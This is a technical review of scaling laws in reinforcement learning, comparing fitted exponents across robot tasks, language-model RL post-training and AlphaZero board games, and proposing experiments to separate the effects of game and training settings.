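Rybkin and colleagues kept network size fixed. In *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) varied both network size and σ, mostly using BRO. Small networks did badly with large batches. A bigger batch usually lowered a large network's TD error on both training data and fresh validation data, but with a small network it lowered the training error and often raised the validation error. Fu and colleagues call this effect TD-overfitting.

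This differs from ordinary overfitting, which usually gets worse with larger networks. Fu and colleagues suspected that the targets were the cause, so they trained a second, passive network to match the main network's targets without influencing them. When a small main network supplied the targets, even a large passive network had high validation error. When a large main network supplied them, smaller passive networks did fairly well. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from poor targets, which a large batch makes the network fit more closely.

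They captured this in a rule for the largest useful batch, which grows with network size up to a limit and shrinks as σ rises:

B = a / [σ^α · (1 + b · N^−β)]

The letters here stand for new constants. On four tasks, the rule missed the measured best batch by 49% on average, but even a batch two to four times too large increased the data needed by only 18%. The exponent β can mean little on its own. It is 0.07 for one task and 12.7 for another, where the formula's best batch drops sharply below roughly 700,000 parameters and hardly changes above that.

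With batch sizes chosen, the data law gains a term for network size:

D(σ, N) = D_min + (a/σ)^α + (b/N)^β

To find the cheapest way to reach a target with a given amount of data, Fu and colleagues minimized σ · N · D. At the best point, a 1% increase in σ saves as much data as a 1% increase in N:

α · (a/σ)^α = β · (b/N)^β

The best network size therefore grows as σ^(α/β). Hilton and colleagues used the same kind of balance to divide compute between network size and experience.

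The law's average error was 10.0% on the settings used to fit it, 14.9% on settings in between and 18.0% on settings outside that range, where either the largest network width or the highest σ was doubled. Fu and colleagues also tried other methods of allocating the same compute, and each method needed more data on average.

| Use of extra compute | Experience needed |
|---|---|
| Larger network and more updates, split by the law | 1.00 |
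| The same split with one fixed batch size | 1.03 |
| Larger network only | 1.11 |
| More updates only | 1.26 |

The best split depends on the task. Fu and colleagues refitted every constant for the four tasks with full sweeps, and the allocation exponents differed between tasks. For 13 other tasks, they used earlier runs that all had a batch size of 128. Fitting each of these tasks separately could be unstable and drive some exponents to zero, so they either shared the exponents within a group of tasks or fitted an average over the group.

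Their definition of compute also leaves out batch size because a GPU can process a batch in parallel. That is reasonable if the concern is waiting time. But larger networks use larger batches and extra updates use smaller ones, so counting FLOPs would raise the measured compute of larger networks and lower that of extra updates. An allocation law based on FLOPs would therefore favour smaller networks and more updates.

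### A sigmoid with a ceiling

Reinforcement learning of a language model starts after the model has learned from a large body of text. For each mathematics problem, the model writes several solutions, and an automatic checker marks the final answers. A policy gradient update then makes the solutions with correct answers more likely.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the effect of the recipe. They measured the share of correct solutions, R, on 1,000 problems kept out of training, and fitted

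R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / [1 + (C_mid/C)^B]

R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the score climbs around that point. The model and the training problems stay fixed, so the curve describes a single run as it continues, not a frontier across network sizes.

Rearranging the formula shows its relation to the Elo laws:

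(R − R₀) / (A − R) = (C/C_mid)^B

The left side divides the gain so far by the gain still to come. If R₀ is 0 and A is 1, this ratio is the odds of success, which rise as a power of compute. If an agent's Elo rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, its success rate against a fixed opponent follows the same curve. So a sigmoid in success rate and a straight line in Elo can be the same law on different scales, with B corresponding to the compute exponent. The values of B and the compute exponent still aren't comparable, because a compute exponent describes a frontier along which networks get larger.

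Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, leaving out the earliest stage of training. The run closely followed the forecast up to 100,000 GPU-hours. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the results up to 45,000.

### Which choices raise the ceiling

To compare recipes, they changed one part of a baseline at a time and fitted a new curve.

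| Change | Ceiling | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit arithmetic in the output layer | rises from 0.52 to 0.61 | no clear gain |
| CISPO or GSPO loss instead of DAPO | much higher | CISPO keeps improving for longer |
| Dropping problems the model solves at least 90% of the time | higher | |
| Larger batches | higher | slower at first |
| Longer solutions (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | higher | slower at first |
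| Larger model | much higher | passes the smaller model with a sixth of the compute |
| Generating solutions continuously during training | about the same | much better |
| Different scaling of rewards within a batch | about the same | about the same |
| More solutions per problem, same total batch | about the same | about the same |

The arithmetic matters because one program generates the solutions and another trains the model on them. Tiny rounding differences give the same words different probabilities in the two programs, and these probabilities determine the size of each update. DAPO, GSPO and CISPO limit the size of those updates in different ways.

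The performance curves for larger batches and longer solutions cross those for smaller batches and shorter solutions. A researcher who chose between them after a short run would pick the option with the lower maximum performance.

The sorting is less clear than the table suggests. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into one recipe, then reversed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Most of these runs reached a similar ceiling and differed mainly in efficiency. Going back to DAPO, for example, lowered the steepness from 2.01 to 1.77 without lowering the ceiling much. The arithmetic fix made little difference to the smaller model but still helped the larger one. A setting can therefore change the ceiling in one recipe and only the speed in another, perhaps because several settings correct the same instability.

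The method of comparison also blurs the distinction. Three repeats of the full recipe gave an error margin of ±0.02 for the ceiling. To compare steepness, Khatri and colleagues set every ceiling to the average and refitted the curves, so any real difference in ceiling would show up as a difference in steepness. They also measured compute in GPU-hours. Continuous generation helps by reducing GPU idle time, and at least part of that gain would disappear if compute were measured in FLOPs.

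### Straight lines that fit just as well

Other researchers describe the same kind of training with a log-linear law:

R = R₀ + k · ln(C/C_ref)

Here *k* is the slope and C_ref is the compute at which the line departs from the starting score. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counts among these *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues), which studied models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Cheng and colleagues fitted both laws to runs of a 14-billion-parameter model. The table uses their fitted constants for that model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, after training on a mixture of mathematics and coding. These fits used only the first 200 training steps.

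| Training steps | Sigmoid | Log-linear | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 28.3% | 28.5% | 0.2 |
| 100 | 40.3% | 37.9% | 2.4 |
| 150 | 43.6% | 43.4% | 0.2 |
| 200 | 44.7% | 47.3% | 2.6 |
| 350 | 45.5% | 54.9% | 9.4 |
| 1,000 | 45.8% | 69.1% | 23.3 |

Up to step 200, noise in the scores could easily hide the difference between the sigmoid and the straight line. After that, the sigmoid barely rises, while the straight line passes 100% after about 9,700 steps. Scores can't exceed 100%, so the linear trend has to end at some point, just as a linear Elo trend has to end at perfect play.

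How soon the two laws' predictions diverge depends on the sigmoid's steepness, B. A sigmoid is nearly straight through the middle of its rise, say from 20% to 80% of the total gain. Over that range, the ratio of gain made to gain remaining grows 16-fold, from 1/4 to 4, which takes 16^(1/B) times as much compute. In this example B is 2.55, so the factor is three. For MATH500, another mathematics test, B is 0.76 after training on mathematics alone, and the factor is 38. The two laws' predictions for MATH500 still agree to within one point at 1,000 steps, so no run of realistic length would show which law is right.

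### Forecasts in mathematics, coding and planning

Cheng and colleagues then continued both training runs to step 350, which took nearly twice the compute used for the fits. The run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the log-linear forecast. The run that also included coding problems levelled off, and the sigmoid better predicted its mathematics, planning and average scores. The two runs had the same base model and algorithm, and the coding problems added only about 10% to the training set, so it seems unlikely that either formula is the right law for reinforcement learning in general. However, one run per mixture is weak evidence about what caused the difference.

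Both laws forecast mathematics scores well but were less reliable for coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues had an easier test in this respect because their held-out problems came from the same collection as the training problems.

The fitted ceilings can also depend heavily on how compute is measured. On LiveCodeBench, a coding test, the model trained on both subjects scored 36.7% at step 200. Fitting the sigmoid to its scores against GPU-hours gives a ceiling of 48.5%, or almost 12 points of further improvement. Fitting it to the same scores against training steps gives a ceiling of 38.0%, or little more than one point. The estimates differ because each step took more GPU-hours as the model's solutions grew longer.

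Cheng and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why both laws fit. They model training as a shift in probability towards strategies that solve the problem, and prove that either law approximates the resulting curve over a short enough range. In one example, where the probability of choosing a valid strategy rises from 65% to 95%, the sigmoid is off by at most 4.9 percentage points and the straight line by at most 1.75. The theory explains why a good fit is weak evidence of what happens outside the fitted range.

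### Changing only the algorithm

He, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared algorithms more directly in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They trained language models to use tools and measured how failure, defined as the negative logarithm of the success rate, falls as three kinds of data increase: different environments, different tasks, and repeated attempts at the same task. They fitted the exponents for both PPO and GRPO, a related method that judges each attempt against others at the same problem instead of using a value network.

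| Exponent, 8-billion-parameter model | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Repeated attempts | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The differences are within one standard error. Across 21 combinations of model, algorithm and subject, the three exponents changed in value but kept the same order, and He and colleagues claim only the order as a general result. These results are good evidence that an exponent can hold when the algorithm changes, but PPO and GRPO are both policy gradient methods, and switching from either to tree search would be a much larger change.

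### The same settings in agents that search

AlphaZero also reuses experience, and the robot results support Neumann and Gros's suspicion that training frequency matters. They also raise a question about batch size, which Jones held constant across networks of very different sizes, as did Neumann and Gros. In one of Fu and colleagues' robot tasks, the best batch size varied about 40-fold with network size. If large batches handicap small networks in board games too, the lower end of a frontier understates what small networks can achieve, and the fitted slope is too steep.

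However, the cause that Fu and colleagues identified may be absent in AlphaZero, because its value targets are game results rather than the network's own predictions, and search improves its move targets. TD-overfitting is a more plausible worry for the search-free method of Boige and colleagues, which learns from the network's own values.

In the language-model results, changing a numerical detail raised a fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, which suggests another reason for caution about plateaus. A chess agent that stops improving may have reached the limit of its training recipe rather than of its network. In Connect Four, the perfect solver rules out this possibility.

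None of these studies used self-play. A robot's task and a mathematics problem stay equally hard as the agent improves, whereas a self-play agent faces a stronger opponent and sees different positions. The studies also didn't vary the number of search simulations per move. In AlphaZero, that number affects both the quality of the training targets and most of the compute used to produce them, so neither the updates-to-data law nor the sigmoid can predict how changing it would affect an Elo slope.

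## Why the reported exponents differ

Training methods can change a fitted scaling law, so some of the variation between games may come from differences in training. The table compares the published results.

| Game and study | Algorithm and network | Settings tuned | Performance measure | Training range | Exponents | Comparable with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, Jones | AlphaZero; fully connected, width and depth vary | search, exploration constant, batch size | Elo from games between agents | runs of up to 10¹² FLOPs (3×3) or 10¹⁷ (9×9) | compute 1.28 | the other AlphaZero games, loosely |
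| Connect Four, Neumann and Gros | AlphaZero; fully connected, width varies | temperature drop | Elo from games between agents | 2 × 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ FLOPs for a full run | size 0.88, compute 0.55, allocation 0.62 | Pentago, Oware |
| Pentago, same study | same | temperature drop | same | 7 × 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ FLOPs for a full run | size 0.87, compute 0.55, allocation 0.63 | Connect Four, Oware |
| Oware, same study | same | temperature drop | same | several orders of magnitude | size 0.75, compute 0.37, allocation 0.49 (all provisional) | Connect Four, Pentago |
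| Starpilot, Zheng and colleagues | A2C; convolutional | batch size, learning rate | Elo from comparing scores | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOPs fitted, 10¹⁹ tested | compute 0.60, allocation 0.44 | Craftax |
| Craftax, same study | A2C; recurrent (with a memory) | batch size, learning rate | same | same | compute 0.56, allocation 0.43 | Starpilot |
| CoinRun, Hilton and colleagues | PPG; convolutional | learning rate at one size | odds of finishing a level | 200 million interactions | compute 0.40 to 0.48 | its own two modes |
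| Three Procgen games, same study | PPG; convolutional | learning rate at one size | intrinsic performance | 200 million interactions | allocation 0.40 to 0.65 | other allocation exponents, loosely |
| Dota 2, same study | PPO; recurrent | learning rate at each size | intrinsic performance | 14 to 83 billion interactions | allocation 0.76 | other allocation exponents, loosely |
| Chess and Go programs since 1957 | mostly hand-written evaluation | varied | Elo | speed during play, not training | about 0.6 per unit of speed | each other |

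(The compute ranges for Connect Four and Pentago follow from the network sizes and the number of network evaluations in a full run, at two operations per parameter.)

Of the compute exponents, only the AlphaZero ones describe how the odds of beating another trained agent rise with training compute. Connect Four, Pentago and Oware make the cleanest comparison because their experiments used the same codebase and nearly all the same settings.

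### Similar numbers for different things

The similarity between the exponents for Craftax (0.56), Starpilot (0.60) and Connect Four (0.55) means very little. A stronger Connect Four agent wins by exploiting its opponent's mistakes, whereas two Starpilot agents play the same level separately and the higher score counts as a win.

A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose an agent's score on a level is its skill μ plus some luck, and that the chance of agent A outscoring agent B follows a logistic curve with scale σ. The Elo gap between them is then

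r_A − r_B = 400 · (μ_A − μ_B) / (σ · ln 10)

Doubling σ, the amount of luck, halves every rating gap between agents. Starpilot's slope would drop from 241 to about 120 points per tenfold increase in compute, and its exponent from 0.60 to 0.30, even if the agents' skills were unchanged.

The two studies also measure compute differently. Zheng and colleagues count all the compute the network uses per frame during training, while Neumann and Gros count only the network evaluations in self-play. This difference probably affects the slopes much less than the scoring does, because the compute that Neumann and Gros omit is a constant fraction of the total in Connect Four.

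Neumann and Gros also derived an exponent of roughly 0.5 from an earlier study of simulated humanoid footballers. That exponent relates strength to frames of experience, not to compute along a frontier of network sizes.

### When a poor setting changes an exponent

A badly chosen setting makes agents weaker, but it doesn't necessarily change the slope. Let L(C) be the Elo lost to the setting at compute C. The measured frontier is

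r = s · log₁₀ C + b − L(C)

An Elo loss that is the same at every compute budget lowers the line without changing its slope. If the loss grows by k points with each tenfold increase in compute, the slope falls from s to s − k and the compute exponent falls by k/400. For example, a loss that grows by 100 points per tenfold increase lowers the exponent by 0.25. The first row of the table below is a made-up frontier with the slope of Connect Four.

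| Effect of the setting | Elo at 10¹³ FLOPs | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ | Compute exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loss | 300 | 520 | 740 | 0.55 |
| Loses 100 points at every budget | 200 | 420 | 640 | 0.55 |
| Loss grows by 100 points per decade | 300 | 420 | 540 | 0.30 |
| Loss shrinks by 100 points per decade, from 200 | 100 | 420 | 740 | 0.80 |

All four lines are perfectly straight, so a close fit doesn't show that the settings were good. The last row may be the most misleading, because its setting only made the small runs worse, but the resulting steep slope makes the algorithm look like it scales well.

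Wasting a constant share of compute also does not change the exponent. If a setting triples the compute needed to reach every rating, it lowers the rating by about 105 points at every compute budget on this frontier.

The key question is therefore whether the best value of a setting changes with compute. In preliminary tests at low budgets, Zheng and colleagues found that the best strength for A2C's entropy bonus, which rewards varied actions, stayed the same as compute grew. But their fitted law for Starpilot has the best batch size growing about 15-fold between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ FLOPs, so any fixed batch size would be a poor choice somewhere in that range.

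### Hex against Connect Four and Pentago

Among the AlphaZero results, the exponents differ most between Hex (1.28) and Connect Four and Pentago (both 0.55). A tenfold increase in compute raises the Hex frontier by 290 more Elo points than the frontiers for the other two games. Neumann and Gros suspected that the game or the depth of the networks caused the difference, but the set-ups differ in several other ways.

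| Possible cause | Hex | Connect Four and Pentago | Likely direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network shape | 1 to 8 layers, 1 to 1,024 neurons wide | fixed depth, 4 to 256 neurons wide | either way |
| Simulations per move | 64, with a modified search | 300 | either way |
| Exploration constant | 1/16 | 2 | may steepen Connect Four and Pentago |
| Positions per batch | about 32,000 | 1,024 | may steepen Hex |
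| Replay buffer | about 2 million positions | 65,536 positions | unknown |
| Tuning | several settings | temperature drop only | may flatten Connect Four and Pentago |
| Compute count | contents not specified | self-play evaluations only | may flatten both |
| Opponents | other Hex agents | other agents for the same game | either way |

Oware provides the best evidence that the compute exponent depends on the game. Its exponent was 0.18 lower than Connect Four's with the same code, which is a quarter of the gap between the reported exponents. But the largest Oware networks trained badly, so part of this difference may come from settings that suited Oware less well.

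Board size probably doesn't explain the difference. One slope fit Jones's Hex boards fairly well from 9 to 81 cells, and a 6×6 Hex board has as many cells as a Pentago board. If the game is responsible, the cause must be how Hex is played.

Testing more network shapes can raise a frontier but never lower it, because the experimenter keeps the best agent at each compute budget. The line gets steeper if deep networks help mainly at high compute, and flatter if very shallow ones help at low compute. Jones's frontier included both deep and very shallow networks.

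There is some evidence that the strongest play did not require a deep network. Jones reached perfect play on 9×9 Hex with two layers of 512 neurons, plus input and output layers, which is not much deeper than the networks Neumann and Gros used. The comparisons of depth in Connect Four and on Procgen were inconclusive, and they concerned size and allocation exponents rather than compute exponents.

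Using 300 search simulations instead of 64 multiplies the compute per position by 4.7. That alone would shift the scaling line without changing its slope. The slope would change only if the extra search helped weak and strong networks by different amounts.

Pentago's slope matches Connect Four's, even though its search per legal move is closer to that of 9×9 Hex. On an empty board, 300 simulations amount to about 43 per legal move in Connect Four but only about one in Pentago, while 64 simulations amount to about 0.8 in Hex. This suggests that the amount of search per legal move doesn't determine the slope. Jones's modified search, which handles a small number of simulations differently from the standard version, could still affect it.

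An exploration constant of 2 may have held back the smallest Connect Four agents, because relying heavily on the network's own move probabilities should do most harm when the network is weak. If so, correcting it would flatten the Connect Four frontier and widen the gap with Hex. This argument rests only on how the search works, since neither study measured the slope at more than one value of the constant. The two studies' values may not be on the same scale either, because Jones's search uses the constant in a different formula.

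With batches of 32,000 positions, a small training budget allows few updates. This may have weakened the agents at the low-compute end of the Hex frontier and made the frontier's slope too steep.

Both board-game studies used a learning rate of 0.001 for networks of every size. Hilton and colleagues found that a good learning rate for their networks was inversely proportional to the square root of the width. By that rule, the best rate would fall eightfold across the Connect Four networks and 32-fold across the widths Jones used. A fixed rate therefore probably suits one end of each frontier better than the other, but nobody has tested which end.

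Differences in tuning may explain some of the gap. Jones adapted his implementation to Hex, while Neumann and Gros deliberately kept the default settings of example code. Their frontiers would be flatter if those defaults worked for small networks but not large ones. They had already raised Connect Four's size exponent from 0.35 to 0.88 by changing their recipe, but the compute exponent under the earlier recipe is unknown.

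### Counting compute and choosing opponents

Jones doesn't specify which operations his compute figures include, but this probably has little effect on the slope. Every Hex agent used 64 simulations per move and the same batch size, so the ratio of search compute to training compute should have been nearly constant. Leaving out either one would therefore mostly change the coefficient.

No plausible omission in counting compute could by itself turn a true exponent of 0.55 into 1.28. Counted compute would have to grow only 2.7-fold whenever true compute grew tenfold.

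The computation most likely to have been left out is the part of running the game and managing the search tree that doesn't depend on the network, and omitting it would also have the opposite effect. It matters most when the network is tiny. If counting it doubled the compute of the smallest runs and left the largest unchanged, the range of compute would shrink from three decades to 2.7, and an exponent of 0.55 would rise to 0.61.

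The choice of opponents can change the exponent. Rating the Hex agents against one top agent raised their exponent from 1.28 to 1.5, although replacing the opponents in Connect Four hardly changed its size exponent. The randomness of the rating games also matters. Neumann and Gros kept the match temperature low because a high one would shrink the Elo differences between players. No one has rated the Hex and Connect Four agents by the same procedure.

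### How much of the gap could settings explain?

We can put rough limits on these explanations. Suppose the true Hex slope were 220 points per tenfold increase in compute, as in Connect Four, and poor settings at low compute accounted for the rest of the measured slope. On the 9×9 board, the climb to perfect play takes a 3.6 order-of-magnitude increase in compute, so the agents at the bottom of it would have to be about 1,060 points stronger than measured. It is very hard to believe that better settings would put agents that now play at random more than halfway to perfect play.

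The weakest fully trained Connect Four agent was almost 1,200 points below perfect play. Closing that gap takes 5.5 decades of compute at the measured slope, but would take only 2.4 at Jones's slope of 510 points per decade. If a better training recipe would have given Connect Four Jones's slope, that recipe would have to reach perfect play from the same starting point with less than a thousandth of the compute. It is possible, but unlikely, that tuning would save that much.

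Smaller errors in both slopes are more plausible. If Jones's slope were 100 points too high and the Connect Four slope 100 points too low, the remaining gap would be 90 points, or 0.23 in the exponent, which is close to the difference between Connect Four and Oware. These corrections are hypothetical, but they show that a modest effect of the game and two moderate effects of training could produce the whole gap. The existing experiments can't show how much each effect contributed, because almost everything differed between them.

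### How 0.73 became 0.50 in language models

Researchers have sorted out a similar disagreement about language models. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues reported that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent at about 0.50. With 1,000 times the compute, the best model would be 155 times as large under the first law and 32 times as large under the second. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla according to their law, and it outperformed larger models trained with similar amounts of compute.

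They suspected that the learning-rate schedule explained the difference. The learning rate usually rises from near zero during a warmup, then decays gradually. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run instead of fitting the decay to each run's length.

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this idea with more than 900 training runs. They closely imitated the 2020 set-up, then changed one part at a time. The table gives the allocation exponent on two collections of web text.

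| Set-up | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the 2020 study | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the output layer's compute | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also match the decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Drop the decay, but tune batch size and optimizer settings for each model size | 0.52 | 0.50 |

(The imitation starts above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues first measured 0.88, then adjusted it for the effects of their large batch size.)

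The learning-rate decay schedule had little effect. Matching it to each run lowered the exponent by only about 0.03, while the three other changes each lowered the RefinedWeb exponent by 0.10 to 0.13. The final set-up reached an exponent of 0.50 with a constant learning rate after warmup.

Leaving out the output layer had such a large effect because the layer accounts for a larger share of the computation in smaller models. The omission understated compute by roughly 10% in the largest models and 90% in the smallest. In a simplified example, two optimal models have true sizes of 10 and 1,000 units. If the true exponent is 0.5, the larger model also trains on 100 times as much text, so it uses 10,000 times as much compute. Without the output layer, the sizes appear to be 1 and 900 units. Size then appears to grow 900-fold and compute 90,000-fold, which gives an exponent of 0.60.

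The long warmup also affected small models most. It lasted about 1.6 billion tokens (pieces of words), longer than some of the best small runs. Small models had to train on extra text to get past it, so the estimated best model size at small budgets was too low and the fitted line too steep. The fixed batch size had a related effect because it left the smallest optimal runs with only a few hundred updates.

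Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute more of the difference to how parameters are counted. They trained five very small models and analysed the same runs twice. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into vectors.

They also explained why the second count can produce a convincing but temporary power law. When a model's depth grows in proportion to its width d, most of its parameters grow as d³ but its embeddings grow only as d. If N is the number of other parameters, the total is

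N_total = N + ω · N^(1/3)

where ω is a constant. The embeddings dominate in small models and become negligible in large ones. A true power law in N_total is therefore a curve when plotted against N, and someone who studies only small models sees a steep part of it. When Pearce and Song simulated the size range of the 2020 study from the 2022 law, they obtained exponents of 0.74 and 0.78, depending on which published version of the law they used.

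The two explanations differ mostly in emphasis. Pearce and Song set out to explain the adjusted exponent of 0.73, from which Kaplan and colleagues had already removed some of the batch-size effect. Pearce and Song's models were also so small that embeddings made up most of the parameters. They still found that tuning mattered, since using one learning rate for all five models gave an exponent of 0.58 instead of 0.49.

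Porian and colleagues found that shortening the warmup and tuning the optimizer greatly improved small language models but made little difference to large ones. In Hex, a fixed batch of 32,000 positions could also have held back small models more than large ones.

The analogy is limited because the language-model correction concerned how to divide compute between model size and training data, whereas the gap between Hex and Connect Four concerns playing strength. In Porian and colleagues' experiments, the first and last set-ups gave nearly the same curve of best loss against compute. The first set-up made small models perform worse but also undercounted their compute, and the two errors almost cancelled. A researcher using it could have predicted the best loss roughly correctly while still choosing the wrong model size.

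### Sweeps of AlphaZero's settings

Varying the settings is the obvious way to test whether they change a slope. In *Analysis of Hyper-Parameters for Small Games*, Wang, Emmerich and colleagues (2020) varied 12 AlphaZero settings for the board game Othello on a 6×6 board. They tried three values of each setting and kept the others at their defaults. *Hyper-Parameter Sweep on AlphaZero General* (2019) describes the same design. Each run took two to three days, and most settings had only one run per value.

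The lowest exploration constant, 0.5, gave the lowest training loss, and so did training only on data from the latest round of self-play. Both settings resemble Jones's choices, but loss was a poor guide to strength in these experiments. In 5×5 Connect Four, agents' ratings sometimes fell while their loss was also falling.

Wang and colleagues then trained 81 agents, covering every combination of three values for each of four settings: the number of self-play rounds, games per round, simulations per move and passes over the training data. These agents and a random player met in a tournament of 3,321 pairings, with ten games per pairing. Adding self-play rounds helped more reliably than adding simulations or passes. In the longest training sessions, agents did best with few passes per round.

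That last result suggests that the best setting can depend on the length of training, which would change the slope of a frontier. But Wang and colleagues fitted no slope, and their data wouldn't easily support one. Every agent had the same network design, and the amount of self-play search varied by a factor of about 27 at most. They also plotted Elo against hours of training, a poor substitute for FLOPs. In the first sweep, eight times as many simulations took only 2.5 times as long.

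The best training target also depended on the game. In 6×6 Othello and both sizes of Connect Four, training only on the value estimate produced the strongest agents. In Gobang, where players try to line up four stones on an open board, training only on the move probabilities did better. This is a problem for any comparison that uses the same training settings for every game, because those settings can be good for one game and poor for another.

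### Hex with the Connect Four code

Training Hex agents with the code that Neumann and Gros used would help separate the effect of the game from that of Jones's implementation. Daliri (2022) came close in his master's thesis, *Experiments with Hex in OpenSpiel and AlphaZero*, by training agents on 6×6 and 8×8 Hex with OpenSpiel, the library used for the Connect Four and Pentago results.

An ordinary self-play agent soon stops trying moves it rates as bad, so it may not learn how to answer them. To improve exploration, Daliri made some agents begin their training games from forced openings of one, two or three moves. He then tested every agent on positions for which MoHex had computed the winning moves.

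With Black to move on 6×6, the agents trained with forced openings led the ordinary agent by 5 to 11 percentage points on average in the first half of training and by 13 to 18 points in the second. On 8×8, the lead of the three best opening schemes grew about 2.5-fold, to roughly 25 points. The effect of forcing openings therefore grew with training. If a change to the training recipe had a similarly growing effect on Elo along a frontier, it would change the exponent.

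Daliri used only one network size per board, so he had no compute frontier along which to measure an Elo slope. Because full matches would have taken 20 to 30 times as long, he scored agents by their percentage of correct moves on test positions, which can't be converted into an Elo slope.

Daliri's set-up differed from the Connect Four experiments in more than the game. He used convolutional networks, 150 simulations per move and batches of 512 positions. The only setting that Neumann and Gros had to adjust for each game was the temperature drop. Daliri chose its timing from a curve he fitted to the values others had used for Go, Connect Four and tic-tac-toe. The curve put the drop after 8 moves in 6×6 Hex and 17 in 8×8, a little under a third of the length of a random game. In Connect Four, Neumann and Gros dropped the temperature well past the middle of an average game.

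## Experiments that would test generality

The published exponents for Hex (1.28) and Connect Four (0.55) come from agents trained with different settings, those of Jones for Hex and those of Neumann and Gros for Connect Four. Training agents for each game with the other game's settings would show how much of the gap comes from the game. Nobody has completed this experiment, but Daliri's Hex agents are a step towards it.

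### Swapping the settings of two studies

The table shows the compute exponents that four explanations of the gap predict.

| Source of the gap | Hex, Hex settings | Hex, Connect Four settings | Connect Four, Hex settings | Connect Four, Connect Four settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The game alone | 1.28 | 1.28 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| The settings alone | 1.28 | 0.55 | 1.28 | 0.55 |
| Half from each | 1.28 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
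| Hex settings steepen only Hex | 1.28 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

All four explanations fit the published results, so testing the two missing combinations would be very useful for telling them apart. If only the game matters, the exponent stays the same when the settings change but can't be carried over to another game. If only the settings matter, the two games share an exponent whenever their agents train the same way, which would best support the idea of universality classes. The last row would be the hardest to work with because settings would affect different games differently, so comparing games under any single recipe could mislead.

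A combination might also produce no straight line, for example because large networks fail to train. That would count against even the weakest claim, that the games share a functional form.

The experiment needs new runs for all four combinations, because the published ones used different rating methods. The 9×9 Hex board is the best choice because it has the widest range of compute between random and perfect play, 3.6 orders of magnitude. The code is a bigger obstacle than the games. Neumann and Gros used OpenSpiel's Python version of AlphaZero, which according to Daliri can't use a GPU or evaluate positions in batches. Adding their recipe to Jones's GPU code would be faster, with a check that it still gives about 0.55 for Connect Four before it is tried on Hex. The recipe also needs a temperature drop for Hex, and the experimenter should try several values and report the slope for each.

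If the recipe matters, the next step is to change one setting at a time, as Porian and colleagues did for language models. They added their corrections cumulatively, so the effect measured for each may depend on the order. Switching settings one by one from the Hex recipe to the Connect Four recipe, and then back in a different order, would show whether the order matters.

### How precise the slopes need to be

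The error in a fitted slope depends on the noise in each rating and on the spread of the compute budgets:

error in slope = σ / √Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

Here σ is the noise in Elo points, xᵢ is the base-10 logarithm of each budget and x̄ is the average of those logarithms. For example, an experiment could use seven budgets half a decade apart, from 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ FLOPs, with 50 Elo of noise in each rating. The budgets lie 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 decades from the middle, and the squared distances add up to 7, so the error is 50/√7, or about 19 Elo per decade. This is equivalent to about 0.05 in the exponent.

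The difference between two such slopes has an error of about 27 Elo per decade. Exponents of 0.55 and 1.3 differ by 300 Elo per decade, 11 times the error, so even a rough experiment would tell them apart. Exponents of 0.55 and 0.60 differ by only 20, which is less than the error.

More runs at each budget reduce the noise. The last column below gives the smallest difference that an experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% significance level.

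| Runs averaged per budget | Noise per point | Error in one exponent | Smallest detectable difference in exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 Elo | 0.047 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 25 Elo | 0.024 | 0.09 |
| 14 | 13 Elo | 0.013 | 0.05 |

Four runs per budget would be more than enough to detect a gap as large as the 0.18 between Connect Four and Oware. Distinguishing 0.55 from 0.60 would take 14 runs per budget.

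The slope is harder to measure when Elo rises over only a short range of compute. If the Hex settings gave Connect Four a slope of 510 Elo per decade of compute, its agents would gain the last 1,200 Elo to perfect play in 2.4 decades. Fitting seven budgets within that range would give an error of 24 Elo per decade instead of 19. The experimenter should therefore use a few pilot runs to find the range in each game before fixing the budgets.

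These calculations cover only random noise, not errors caused by the experimental set-up. When Porian and colleagues replicated the 2020 language-model study on the RefinedWeb dataset, the 95% confidence interval for the allocation exponent was 0.82 to 0.85, far above the 0.50 they found after correcting the set-up.

Published confidence intervals can also be too narrow. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) re-examined one of the methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used for their 2022 law. Intervals as narrow as the published ones would have required more than 600,000 experiments, but Hoffmann's team probably ran fewer than 500.

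### A wider grid of games and algorithms

Two games can't show which features make games scale alike. A larger study could use games that come in several sizes, including some where players fill the board (Hex, Othello, small-board Go and Gobang) and some where they empty it (Checkers and Oware). It would measure a frontier for each game with four algorithms, once with fixed settings and once with settings retuned for each compute budget.

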